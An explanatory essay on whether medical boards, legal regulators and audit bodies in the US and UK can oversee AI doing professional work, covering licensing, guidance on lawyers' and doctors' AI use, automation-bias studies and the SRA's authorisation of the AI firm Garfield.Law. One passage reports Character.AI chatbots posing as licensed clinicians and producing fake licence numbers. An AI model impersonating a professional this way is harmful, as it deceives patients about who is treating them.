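# Can medical boards, bar regulators and accountancy bodies oversee AI practitioners?

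## What professional regulators do and what overseeing AI would require

A professional regulator licenses, guides, inspects or disciplines the members of a profession. Doctors, lawyers and accountants all answer to regulators because patients, clients and investors usually cannot judge the quality of the work until it is too late. The law therefore reserves certain tasks for people who have shown they can do them, and gives someone the power to stop those who do them badly. Nearly everything in this system concerns individual people, who sit the examinations, hold the licences and can lose them.

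AI systems now do some of the same tasks as doctors, lawyers and accountants. In Utah software renews prescriptions, in England it prepares small debt claims, and auditors use it to examine company accounts. Whether the bodies that oversee these professionals can also oversee the software depends partly on the body, because regulators have very different powers and some of the best known have hardly any.

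### Who regulates whom

In the United States, states rather than the federal government license doctors. Each state has a Medical Practice Act, which sets the requirements for practising medicine and gives a state medical board authority to enforce them. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes a typical board as volunteer physicians and members of the public, most of them appointed by the governor. A paid staff of attorneys, investigators and licensing specialists does the daily work. Licence fees fund the board, though the legislature usually decides how much it gets. Accountancy has a similar arrangement. According to *Exam Partners*, a page from the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, 55 boards license certified public accountants (CPAs), write rules of conduct and discipline those who break them.

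The General Medical Council (GMC) is the only body that licenses doctors in the United Kingdom. It sets standards, approves training, keeps the register and acts against doctors who seriously depart from the standards, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) sets out. The government wants to replace most of the Medical Act 1983, which gives the GMC its powers. The replacement is still a draft, and on 3 December ministers opened a second consultation, the *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026).

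Courts regulate American lawyers. In most states the supreme court admits lawyers, adopts the conduct rules and makes the final decisions on discipline, while a state bar or disciplinary office handles cases on its behalf. In New York, an intermediate appeal court, the Appellate Division, has this role. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates more than 200,000 solicitors. According to the SRA's *How we work*, it began as the regulation board of the Law Society, the solicitors' own association, and changed its name to stress its independence.

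Professional associations, which are easily confused with regulators, mainly advise. The American Bar Association drafts model rules of conduct, but these bind lawyers only in states whose courts adopt them. Membership of the New York State Bar Association is voluntary, and its reports are influential but not binding. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) comes closer to having regulatory power because it prepares and scores the accountants' licensing examination. With NASBA, it also approves the Uniform Accountancy Act, a model statute that does not bind the states (Journal of Accountancy, *Firm mobility and updated definition of attest included in updated UAA*, 2014). The FSMB represents the medical boards but cannot license or discipline anyone. Any guidance these organisations publish on AI is therefore advisory.

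Auditing has a public regulator outside the profession, which medicine and law mostly lack. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and brings enforcement cases, as the law firm Parker Poe explains in *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Its British counterpart, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has ultimate responsibility for approving, inspecting and punishing auditors.

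The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) both represents accountants and regulates audit firms. It registers, inspects and disciplines the firms because the FRC has delegated those tasks to it and three similar institutes. The FRC still inspects "public interest entity" audits itself, chiefly those of listed companies, banks and insurers. At the end of 2025 ICAEW was responsible for 1,835 of the 3,422 registered audit firms, according to *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026). As a safeguard, the FRC can take back a single case or a whole task under its *Delegation Agreements*, amended in July 2022. The 12-member board that oversees ICAEW's regulatory work must also exclude ICAEW's office-holders, and it has as many lay members as accountants, according to ICAEW's *Oversight by the IRB*. ICAEW also licenses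 firms to do some legal work, since the Legal Services Board's *Approved regulators* lists it for probate and the administration of oaths.

### The instruments

Much of a regulator's work is controlling entry to the profession. An applicant must pass an examination and usually work under supervision for a period. A UK auditor needs 36 months of supervised work, and the professional bodies have agreed that at least 44 weeks of this must be training in audit itself. The regulator then issues a licence, which the holder must typically renew and can keep only by continuing to train.

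An American medical licence is issued to an individual and is not limited to a specialty. A board does not license someone as a cardiologist or a dermatologist, and the law does not strictly require specialist certification. An AI system permitted only to renew prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs fits badly into this scheme. Accountancy offers a closer model, since the firm needs permission as well as the individual. NASBA's *Ninth Edition of the Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025) has a section on firm permits and peer review, in which accountants from one firm check another's work. The British register likewise lists firms alongside 8,695 "responsible individuals", the people who may sign audit reports.

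The conduct rules that licensed professionals must follow also assume a human being. Among the examples of unprofessional conduct in the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, failing to meet the accepted standard of care, overprescribing and keeping poor records would make sense as charges against software, but drug abuse, sexual misconduct and felony convictions would not.

Medical boards mostly learn of problems through complaints and reports from patients, hospitals and other boards. They investigate, hold a hearing, and can then reprimand or fine the doctor, require training, impose probation, limit the doctor's practice, or suspend or revoke the licence. If patients are in immediate danger, they can suspend the licence before the investigation ends. The SRA can fine solicitors, prosecute them before an independent tribunal that can strike them off, and close a firm that puts its clients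 at serious risk, according to the SRA's *Who we are and what we do*.

Complaints work tolerably well for overseeing doctors because each doctor's errors are their own. But a single AI system can serve patients in many states at once, and the same fault recurs wherever it runs, so a board with one complaint sees only a small part of the pattern. The FSMB alerts a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of the board's licensees, but this service tracks named physicians.

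Inspection is the regulatory tool closest to what overseeing AI would require, because inspectors do not wait for a complaint. It is strongest in auditing. ICAEW visited 362 firms in 2025 as part of a six-year cycle, and inspectors from all four institutes keep finding the same faults, including thin evidence, poor documentation and too little challenge to management's estimates. However, inspectors learn how audits go wrong by reading the files of finished ones, which is different from running an AI system on thousands of cases to see where it fails.

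### Unauthorised practice

Unauthorised practice means doing work that the law reserves to licence holders without holding a licence. The range of reserved work varies widely by jurisdiction. In England and Wales, Parliament reserved six legal activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly transfers of property and court papers), probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Doing any of them without entitlement is a crime, but anyone may give legal advice, as the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* explains. Software that tells a tenant how strong her case is therefore doesn't break this rule in England, though software that issued the claim on her behalf might. In most American states the advice alone could count as unauthorised practice, because courts there define the practice of law broadly enough to include advice on a particular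 person's case.

Accountancy law is closer to the English approach. In Minnesota, the statute headed *Unlawful Acts* allows only licensees and people with equivalent privileges to issue reports that result from "attest" services, meaning audits and similar work in which an accountant vouches for someone else's figures. Guam's accountancy act, which PolicyRisk reproduces under the title *Unlawful Acts*, has a similar restriction but expressly allows people without a licence to prepare tax returns and accounts. So a machine can do the bookkeeping without the involvement of any accountancy board, but it cannot issue the audit opinion.

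States have already begun to apply the idea to AI in medicine. Some regulators think that using software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether an insurer can refuse to pay, may count as practising medicine without a licence. By August 2025 six states required a qualified professional to review such refusals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor*. Pennsylvania went to court in May 2026 to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians, after test bots produced fake licence numbers on request.

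The ban is the main power professional regulators have over people and companies outside the profession. A regulator can use it to stop an AI company, but a prohibition alone gives nobody the power to set conditions, demand performance data or check the system again in six months.

### Practice and product

Practice regulation governs who may do professional work and how they must do it, while product regulation governs whether a product is safe and effective enough to be sold. In American medicine, state boards regulate surgeons and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the scalpels they use. The FSMB applied this division to AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), writing that a medical board has authority over the physician who uses a tool but not over the tool. The UK's product regulator for medicine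 is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Amendments to the government's Health Bill would support a future licensing regime for medical devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). Law and accountancy have no equivalent product regulator in either country, so a legal drafting program, for example, needs no approval before it goes on sale.

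The division works as long as a product does nothing until a professional uses it. It is harder to apply to a system like UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc adjusts insulin doses, orders laboratory tests and checks in with patients between visits, within limits that a clinician has set. The FDA cleared it as a product, but it does things that a state legislature would recognise as medicine. FDA clearance also covers a specific intended use. Brad Sherman, a lawyer at the FSMB giving his personal views, warned in a talk to regulators that this use is usually narrower than the sales pitch. Sherman (2026) also said in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* that if a tool acts inside a licensed person's practice, a board has authority over the person, but whether it has authority over the tool depends on the statute.

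### Tool, service, practitioner

Professional regulators would find AI harder to oversee the further a licensed professional is from the decision. An AI tool is a system whose output a licensed professional reviews before acting on it, such as software that marks a suspicious shadow on a scan for a radiologist to judge. Existing regulation can handle this use of AI fairly easily because the radiologist is licensed and makes the decision.

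In an AI-delivered service, AI does most of the work, but a named professional or licensed firm remains answerable for it. An example is an English law firm whose software drafts the letters and court papers for small debt claims while its solicitors answer for the results. The regulator can still discipline someone, though that person may have had little to do with any given letter.

An AI practitioner does work normally reserved to a licensed professional without a professional approving each case. In Utah, the company Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions fits this definition once it passes its opening phase, in which physicians review the renewals. After that, a board investigating a renewal will not find a licensee who made the decision.

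Real systems do not always fit one of these categories. UpDoc's clinicians set the limits but do not approve each dose, so it could be called a practitioner, or a service if the clinician remains responsible for everything it does within those limits. The label matters less than who checked the case and who is liable if the decision was wrong.

### What a competent overseer needs

Any body overseeing AI that does professional work needs legal authority, knowledge of that work, the ability to test the system, staff and money, and independence.

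To oversee AI, a regulator would need legal authority over the system or the company behind it, including the power to approve the system before it starts work, demand its records, impose conditions and switch it off. Most professional statutes give regulators power over licensed people and firms, and extending those statutes is slow. The British government consulted in 2021 on regulating physician associates, a new group of human clinicians, by statute, and the order came into force in December 2024.

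Professional regulators start with an advantage because they know the work. It takes that knowledge to judge that a renewal was wrong for a particular patient, or that an auditor should not have accepted a particular estimate. Accuracy scores cannot replace this judgment, because someone first has to decide what the right answer was.

To test an AI system, a regulator would have to run it on enough cases to learn how often it fails, on whom and how badly, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the patients change. An examination does not do this, because it assesses a candidate at one point in time. The UK bodies that supervise auditors are still some way from being able to do such testing. The FRC named understanding the technology firms are adopting as one of these bodies' two main challenges.

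A regulator needs enough staff and money to use its other powers. Its regulatory capacity consists of staff, money, skills, data and legal powers. Medical boards get their money largely from doctors' fees, and they would collect no licence fee for software unless a legislature created one. A regulator's base can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. ICAEW lost about 8% of its registered audit firms in 2025, partly because of mergers and retirements.

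An independent overseer decides in the interest of the public rather than the people it oversees. A body of doctors may be too hard on software that competes with doctors, and a body that relies on AI companies for its expertise may be too soft on them. Either failure is usually called regulatory capture. A regulator that is independent of the profession can still face political pressure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which controls the PCAOB's budget and appointments, removed four of the PCAOB's five board members in 2026. A commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), argued that there was reason to suspect that PCAOB inspectors were under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. This is a suspicion rather than a finding, but it concerns a regulator that is about as independent of its profession as any in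 medicine, law or accountancy.

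## The case for regulating the professional who uses AI

The simplest way to oversee AI in medicine, law and accountancy is to change very little. A solicitor who sues the wrong company is responsible for the mistake, whether it came from a trainee, an old textbook or a chatbot. On this view, regulators should treat AI as they treat trainees and textbooks, and focus on the solicitor.

Supporters argue that professionals already owe duties of competence, confidentiality, honesty and supervision, whatever tools they use. A professional who can lose money or a licence over an error also has good reason to check the software's work before relying on it. On this view, the regulator has to judge what the professional did, such as whether she understood the tool and could explain her decision, but not the software itself.

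Regulating the professional who uses AI would spare regulators from acquiring most of the legal powers and technical expertise they lack. A medical board would need no new statute, since it already has power over the doctor, and no engineers, since deciding whether a doctor took proper care is its ordinary work. Rules about conduct also go out of date more slowly than rules about products. For example, a doctor's duty to have a reason for every prescription still applies when new models are released. The FSMB argued in its 2024 policy that attempts to regulate particular uses of AI in medicine would fail because regulators could not keep pace with the technology.

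### Old duties, longer guidance

The FSMB settled on this view before chatbots were in common use. After a symposium in November 2019, its taskforce concluded that boards should treat AI as a tool and start with the responsibilities of the doctors who choose to use it. In the 2024 policy, the FSMB kept this approach, telling boards to keep their power to discipline doctors who misuse AI and warning them against "over-regulation and regulatory overreach" into matters outside their purview. A board has only the powers its legislature has given it, so the warning is partly legal advice.

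The FSMB also said that boards should scrutinise a doctor more closely as the software's work comes closer to practising medicine, because the risk to patients generally rises. A doctor would face few questions about using a scheduling program but many about using one that proposes diagnoses.

The American Bar Association took a similar approach in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, its first formal guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content on request. The ABA reviewed lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and candour to the court, according to a summary by the law firm Farrell Fritz. It even said lawyers might conceivably one day have to use such tools to do certain tasks competently. The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee was equally relaxed that summer, writing that lawyers needed "guardrails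 and not hard-and-fast restrictions", the NY Daily Record (2024) reported.

Two years later the guidance for lawyers is much longer. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, run to 96 pages. They have separate guidelines on conflicts of interest, fees, recording conversations, AI systems that deal with the public, and agentic AI, which is software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026) reports that the association hopes they will help keep legal decisions "in human hands". They do not amend New York's rules of professional conduct, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) points out, so on paper lawyers' duties remain the same.

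In August 2026 a committee of the New York City Bar called for a national framework on AI within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee still focused on the lawyer, holding that AI cannot substitute for professional legal judgment. But it evidently wanted the rules themselves to address AI, going further than the 2024 guardrails.

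Agentic AI has put the most strain on the old duties. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a November 2023 version, and covers agentic AI because the state's supreme court asked the State Bar to address it. The State Bar tells lawyers not to let these systems make substantive legal decisions, give advice, or prepare and file pleadings without a lawyer's meaningful supervision and review. AI may not file documents or communicate with a court on its own. Lawyers must also do more to control systems that have more freedom to act.

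The Florida Bar may go further than requiring lawyers to check AI's work, by barring AI agents from some tasks altogether. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported on 3 December that, under a proposed advisory opinion, AI agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A review committee was due to vote on the proposal the following week, and a final vote would probably come in the spring. Under such a ban, a lawyer might read every line of a deposition that an agent took, find nothing wrong with it, and still be in breach. The bar would be deciding which work a human must do, which the general duty of competence leaves open.

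Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has issued two rounds of guidance to auditors on AI. Its *AI in audit* (2025) covered what firms should document about their AI tools, and its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covered how those tools can damage an audit. Neither adds to the auditing standards. In the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that it is people, "the firms and Responsible Individuals", who are accountable for audit quality. The FRC described the March document as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and said it was codifying good practice rather than responding to bad audits.

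Elsewhere in accountancy the rules refer to technology in general. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine large sets of electronic data. The amendments deal with how auditors test the data and follow up what the software finds, and apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many national bodies adopt or adapt, revised it for technology in 2023. Under the revised code, accountants must decide whether using a technology's output is appropriate for the purpose before they use it.

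### What a careful professional has to do

The table sets out what the FSMB, the State Bar of California and the FRC ask for. Only the State Bar describes how its own binding rules apply. The FSMB cannot discipline anyone, and the FRC assesses firms against its auditing standards, not its guidance.

| | Doctors (FSMB, 2024) | Lawyers (California, 2026) | Auditors (FRC, 2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
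| Competence | Know the tool's design, its training data and its outputs | Understand its capabilities, data sources, limits and risks; reassess from time to time | Train staff in when to use the tool and how to read its output |
| Checking | Apply human judgment to every output | Review and approve every output, decision and filing | Review in proportion to the tool and its use |
| Disclosure | Tell patients when and how AI plays a part; get consent first | Consider telling the client; obey any court rule on disclosure | Show that any use of client data is lawful |
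| Records | Record how the tool affected care, and the reasons for departing from its advice | No separate duty to record checks | Describe the tool centrally and note its version, inputs and use on the audit file |
| Supervision | Hospitals should train doctors and review tools regularly | Managers must set policies and train staff | Firms approve tools centrally and control which versions teams can use |

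Positions on disclosure vary most, even within one profession. The FSMB wants doctors to explain AI's role to patients, including its limitations. Florida's proposed opinion recommends telling clients when they are dealing with an AI program, and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. New York's courts, by contrast, have a rule in force since 1 June that lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without saying so, provided they carefully review the result, according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026). This fits the accountability argument, because a judge who holds the lawyer responsible for every word has little need to know who or what drafted it. Patients and clients have more reason to know, because they may want to refuse the use of AI.

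Records matter most if regulators are to judge conduct alone, because without them a regulator cannot tell whether a check was done. Under the audit guidance, an inspector can expect a file to show which version of a tool the team used, what data or prompts it was given, and how the output affected the team's conclusion. California has no equivalent, so a disciplinary investigator there would often have to rely on the lawyer's own account.

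The FSMB's approach to records may give busy doctors a small incentive to accept AI advice, because rejecting it takes slightly more writing. The record must show how the tool was used in either case, but a doctor who rejects the advice should also document why, while one who accepts it should be prepared to give a reason. The FSMB said that following AI advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

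Lawyers' professional bodies treat supervising software much like supervising a junior. The New York State Bar Association covers non-lawyer staff, vendors and automated systems in a single guideline, and the State Bar of California says that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". The comparison is useful but limited, because a partner learns a junior's weaknesses over months and can expect them to change slowly, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a drafting program overnight. The California bar says lawyers should reassess a system periodically and whenever they give it a new kind of task, but it does not say how.

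### How good does the tool have to be?

None of this guidance sets a minimum standard of performance for AI tools. The State Bar of California, for example, does not specify how many wrong citations in a hundred would make a research tool unfit for use. Its warning not to rely on generalised marketing assurances is about confidentiality, and it suggests consulting an IT specialist. The FSMB expects doctors to use their knowledge of a tool's design and training data to assess its reliability and spot bias, which few doctors could do. More realistically, it asks hospitals and insurers that choose a tool to give doctors reports on its performance.

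The FRC comes closest to an answer. Its 2025 guidance tells firms to document why they are confident that a tool works as intended, including who is responsible for it, what certification process it went through and what tests that involved. If a firm buys the tool and cannot get this information, it may rely on independent assurance. The 2026 guidance describes three things that could go wrong. The output may be deficient because it contains inventions, omissions, distorted meanings, bad reasoning or contradictions. An auditor may misread a sound output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of the contracts. Or the firm's method may break auditing standards even though the tool works and staff use it as instructed.

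Firms can reduce these risks through the tool's design, certification, staff training and human review. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) says all four are meant to produce "appropriate confidence", and that how much of each a firm needs is a matter of professional judgment. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a useful checklist that includes testing tools for consistently appropriate outputs, then monitoring them for unexpected behaviour. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026) advises auditors to start with the worked examples because the factsheet takes time to digest.

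There is a reasonable case for leaving out numbers, because how good a tool must be depends on what happens to its output. The Financial Reporting Council notes that a team that uses a language model for research and checks every result against the cited source may need to document less about the model, because the checking makes its faults matter less. The international ethics code similarly lists factors for the accountant to weigh, including how far she will rely on the output, whether the technology has been suitably tested for the purpose, and whether she can explain it or consult an expert who can.

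A worked example published by the FRC in 2025 shows what good judgment would look like. An imaginary firm builds an AI tool to find suspicious journals, the individual entries in a company's books, where fraud is often hidden. The tool flags entries that are unusual compared with the rest. The firm realises that a transaction consistently posted to the wrong sort of account will not look unusual, so it adds fixed rules to catch such transactions. During an audit, the tool flags some journals because their values are odd for their description. The auditors find that the values are correct but the descriptions are wrong. Other journals with the same description, which the tool passed, may therefore be the risky ones, so the auditors examine those too.

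An auditor who did all this would be using the tool well, and an inspector could see that from the file. But the FRC does not say what share of fraudulent journal entries the tool ought to catch. The imaginary firm tests its tool on real and synthetic data. A real firm could do the same and document the process thoroughly while accepting a low detection rate.

A regulator that oversees only the professional may still have to judge the software. Regulators usually punish unreasonable conduct rather than every bad outcome, and whether it was reasonable to trust a tool depends partly on how trustworthy the tool was. The FSMB's policy warns boards against regulating tools, but it also asks developers to design tools that boards can audit and understand, so that a board can decide whether a doctor who relied on one fell below the standard of care. It also proposes that the FSMB itself document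 the capabilities and limitations of the most common tools for boards to use. These positions are consistent because a board can examine a tool as evidence without regulating it, though it needs someone who knows how to do so.

Two equally careful professionals can also get different results because their software differs. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning, Barry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a general reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview), with a legal product that draws on a database of sources (Vincent AI), or with no AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much of it as students without AI. Both models are old now, and law students are not practising lawyers. But because the assignment was random, the difference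 came from the tools and the way people worked with them. A bar regulator that looked only at each student's diligence would have missed a good part of that difference.

### Does liability make people check?

The argument leans heavily on the idea that people who answer for errors will look for them. A simple sum shows when self-interest alone would make a professional check. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a careful check would find the error, *q* the chance that an error which slips through comes back to the professional, and *L* what it then costs her. Checking is worth its cost *c* when

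*p* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that software gets one letter in 50 wrong, a careful check finds 80% of the errors, one missed error in ten leads to a complaint, and a complaint costs the lawyer £20,000. Checking a letter is then worth £32 to her. If the software improves until it gets only one letter in 500 wrong, checking is worth £3.20, and a purely selfish lawyer would stop checking. These figures are invented, and most professionals care about their clients as well as about avoiding fines. But with any realistic figures, the financial incentive to check falls as the software makes fewer errors.

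The harm also falls, since there are fewer errors to miss, but critics worry about volume. One error in every 500 letters is 2,000 errors in a million, and a professional who no longer reads the letters will miss nearly all of them.

A regulator can strengthen the incentive to check AI output by imposing heavier penalties, which raises *L*, or by inspecting files, which raises *q*. Accountability is therefore a more convincing safeguard in auditing, which has routine inspections, than in medicine. Fee rules affect *c*. The State Bar of California and the New York guidelines let lawyers charge for time spent reviewing AI output, so a lawyer who bills by the hour is paid for checking. Under a fixed fee, which a firm handling small debts in bulk might charge, time spent checking reduces the lawyer's profit.

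Professionals who want to find errors can still miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine or to stop looking for problems because the machine has not raised any. The FRC names this bias as a risk when a person has to decide whether an agentic system should proceed, and wants firms' training to counter it. The State Bar of California makes the related point that generative AI projects confidence in a way that encourages people to trust it.

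Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw sound recommendations throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in marked the answers.

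Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups received good advice on half of the cases, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores on the other half by more than the average gap. These doctors had more training in AI than most of their colleagues will get, and they were free not to use the chatbot.

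Defenders of accountability can fairly object that the trial has limits. It was small, and the advice it tested was wrong half the time, which is far worse than any tool a hospital would buy. The comparison group had good AI advice rather than none, so the result does not show that doctors do worse with AI than without it. Most importantly, the cases were on paper, so no patient could be hurt and no doctor could lose a licence. The trial therefore measured trained doctors' ability to notice errors when little is at stake, while the argument for accountability is about what they do when a lot is at stake.

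An older experiment is more encouraging on this point. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had volunteers work with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and held some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those volunteers were misled by the aid's mistakes less often than the others. Accountability therefore seems to reduce these errors, though not eliminate them, at least in a laboratory and when people answer for the right thing.

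In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The fine was widely publicized, yet courts have since punished many other lawyers for the same thing. Each was personally responsible for the filing and could have looked up a case in minutes. We can't infer from these punishments how often lawyers check, because nobody counts the briefs in which a lawyer caught a made-up case before filing. But they show that a known penalty and an easy check are not enough to make every lawyer check.

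Defenders can accept all of this and still think their arrangement is the best available. Doctors have long managed with blood tests and scanners whose results they cannot verify themselves. The relevant test is whether patients do better with a doctor who uses AI imperfectly than with one who doesn't use it. If checking is weak, the regulator can demand better records, sample files, and punish professionals who approve AI output without checking it, all of which it already knows how to do. Better working methods would also help. The FRC's guidance encourages firms to decide in advance where in a process a human must stop and check the work, and Kingsley Napley notes that reviewers should be competent to spot deficiencies.

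I find the comparison with blood tests and scanners the weakest part of this reply.

 

Separate regulators oversee laboratories and scanner manufacturers, so a doctor who trusts a scanner is relying on someone else's inspection. The same is true of FDA-cleared AI. Legal and audit software has no such regulator, so the professional's check is the only one. The accountability argument is therefore least supported in law and accountancy, where oversight depends on it most.

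Holding the professional responsible may also be unfair. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people tend to blame the nearest human when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. A doctor is in that position when she follows a tool that her hospital chose, on a point where its reasoning is too complex for anyone to understand. The FSMB asks her for a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and an explanation of why acting on it met the standard of care. Punishing her might make other doctors more careful, but the tool would go on giving the same advice in other hospitals.

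### Cases that nobody reviews

The argument so far assumes that a professional sees each case before anything happens. This is true of an AI tool by definition, but it becomes less true as the software does more. The Financial Reporting Council defines a "human in the loop" as someone who directs, authorises *or* reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. In an agentic system, this person may set the goal, supply information and check the work only at certain points. An auditor could therefore meet the definition without reading most of what the system did.

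Volume alone can make it impossible to review every case. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of 500 prescription renewals a day would need nearly 17 hours. Checking a sample instead is a sensible way to monitor a system, but it makes her accountable for how the system performs rather than for her judgment of each patient. To decide whether she monitored it well, a regulator would have to know what error rate she should have accepted, which is a question about the software.

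Audit regulation adapts better to AI-delivered services than medical licensing does because it covers firms as well as individuals. A firm can answer for how it chose, tested and monitored a system even if no individual looked at a given entry.

The argument relies on judging how well a professional checks the AI's work, so it fails for an AI practitioner that nobody checks, such as Utah's prescription system after its opening phase. Regulators can forbid this kind of practice, as California does for court filings and as Florida's bar proposes for depositions and negotiations. A ban is easy to state and keeps a human answerable for every case, but it hurts people who would otherwise get no help, such as a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer to review the work.

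The other option is to extend oversight to AI systems that do professional work. The FSMB left this option open in 2024, when it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that they could continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

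## The case for licensing AI services through professional regulators

To oversee AI that works without a professional approving each case, a regulator would have to license either the software or the company behind it. Supporters want the bodies that already license doctors, lawyers and accountants to do this. They argue that people who know the work should decide which AI may do it, and that licensing is a suitable form of oversight because a regulator can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it.

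Medical boards already handle complaints about doctors who renew prescriptions carelessly, so they could hold software to the same standard. If software renewed a blood pressure drug for a patient whose last kidney test was three years ago, the board could ask what a sensible doctor would have done.

A licence would also give regulators an option between banning a service and doing nothing. They could restrict the service to certain drugs or to claims below a certain value, require insurance and records, and relax the limits as evidence builds up. The company would have to show that it met the conditions before offering the service, whereas a regulator that relies on complaints has to wait until something goes wrong.

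### Whose expertise counts

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, made the argument about expertise in a letter to the head of the FSMB on 30 July. Ten other organisations also signed it, including a teachers' and health workers' union, the National Association of Social Workers and Physicians for a National Health Program. The groups wrote because Utah's AI office was continuing a pilot of AI prescription renewals that the state's medical licensing board wanted to suspend.

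According to the letter, medical boards exist because judging medical practice takes specialised knowledge, acquired through training, licensure and supervision. State bodies that know about technology but cannot license doctors should therefore defer to the boards on medical practice and patient safety. The signatories argued that "generalized AI expertise" should not be enough to override a board. They also disputed that prescription renewals are routine, since someone has to notice when the patient's condition has changed, a new drug interacts with the old one or a laboratory test is overdue.

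The signatories support the claim that medical boards should decide, yet they want the boards to decide against AI practitioners, at least for now. They want a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances, and they point out that no software holds a medical licence. Some of their other demands would still make good licence conditions. They want companies to record what information a system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded, and to tell patients how much a physician reviewed.

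The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' association, took a similar position in 2018, when it adopted the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist clinicians rather than replace them.

Even if doctors judge medicine better than technology officials do, they may lack the expertise to oversee software. A physician who can recognize one wrong renewal may not know how to find the others among 10,000, or why the system made them. The signatories seem to accept part of this, because they ask boards to work with federal regulators where a system may count as a medical device.

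### Garfield.Law

A professional regulator in England has licensed an AI-delivered service. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it called the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded the firm to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

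Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a case proceeds. The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the client has a claim and is still in time to bring it, and uses company records to check whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts either a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, which tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI system. The letter goes out once the client has checked the facts. If the debtor replies, the software drafts a response. If the dispute continues, it can issue the claim, apply for judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, answer a defence and prepare the papers for trial. Young told the Law Gazette that it could do everything except the oral argument.

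The approval took eight months. According to its statement, the SRA sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also looked at how the firm was managing the risk of hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact.

As a result, the software cannot propose case law, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. The ban on case law is a good argument for letting lawyers regulate legal AI, because seeing its value required knowledge of small claims more than of language models. Small debt claims seldom depend on precedent, so clients lose little, and the firm avoids citing invented cases, a mistake that has embarrassed many lawyers who use chatbots.

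The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. A plumber who reads a draft letter can confirm that the invoice was for £900 and is unpaid. He probably can't tell whether the letter meets the court's requirements or whether the software got the debtor's defence wrong. Approving the letter lets him control his case and correct factual errors, but someone else has to check for legal ones.

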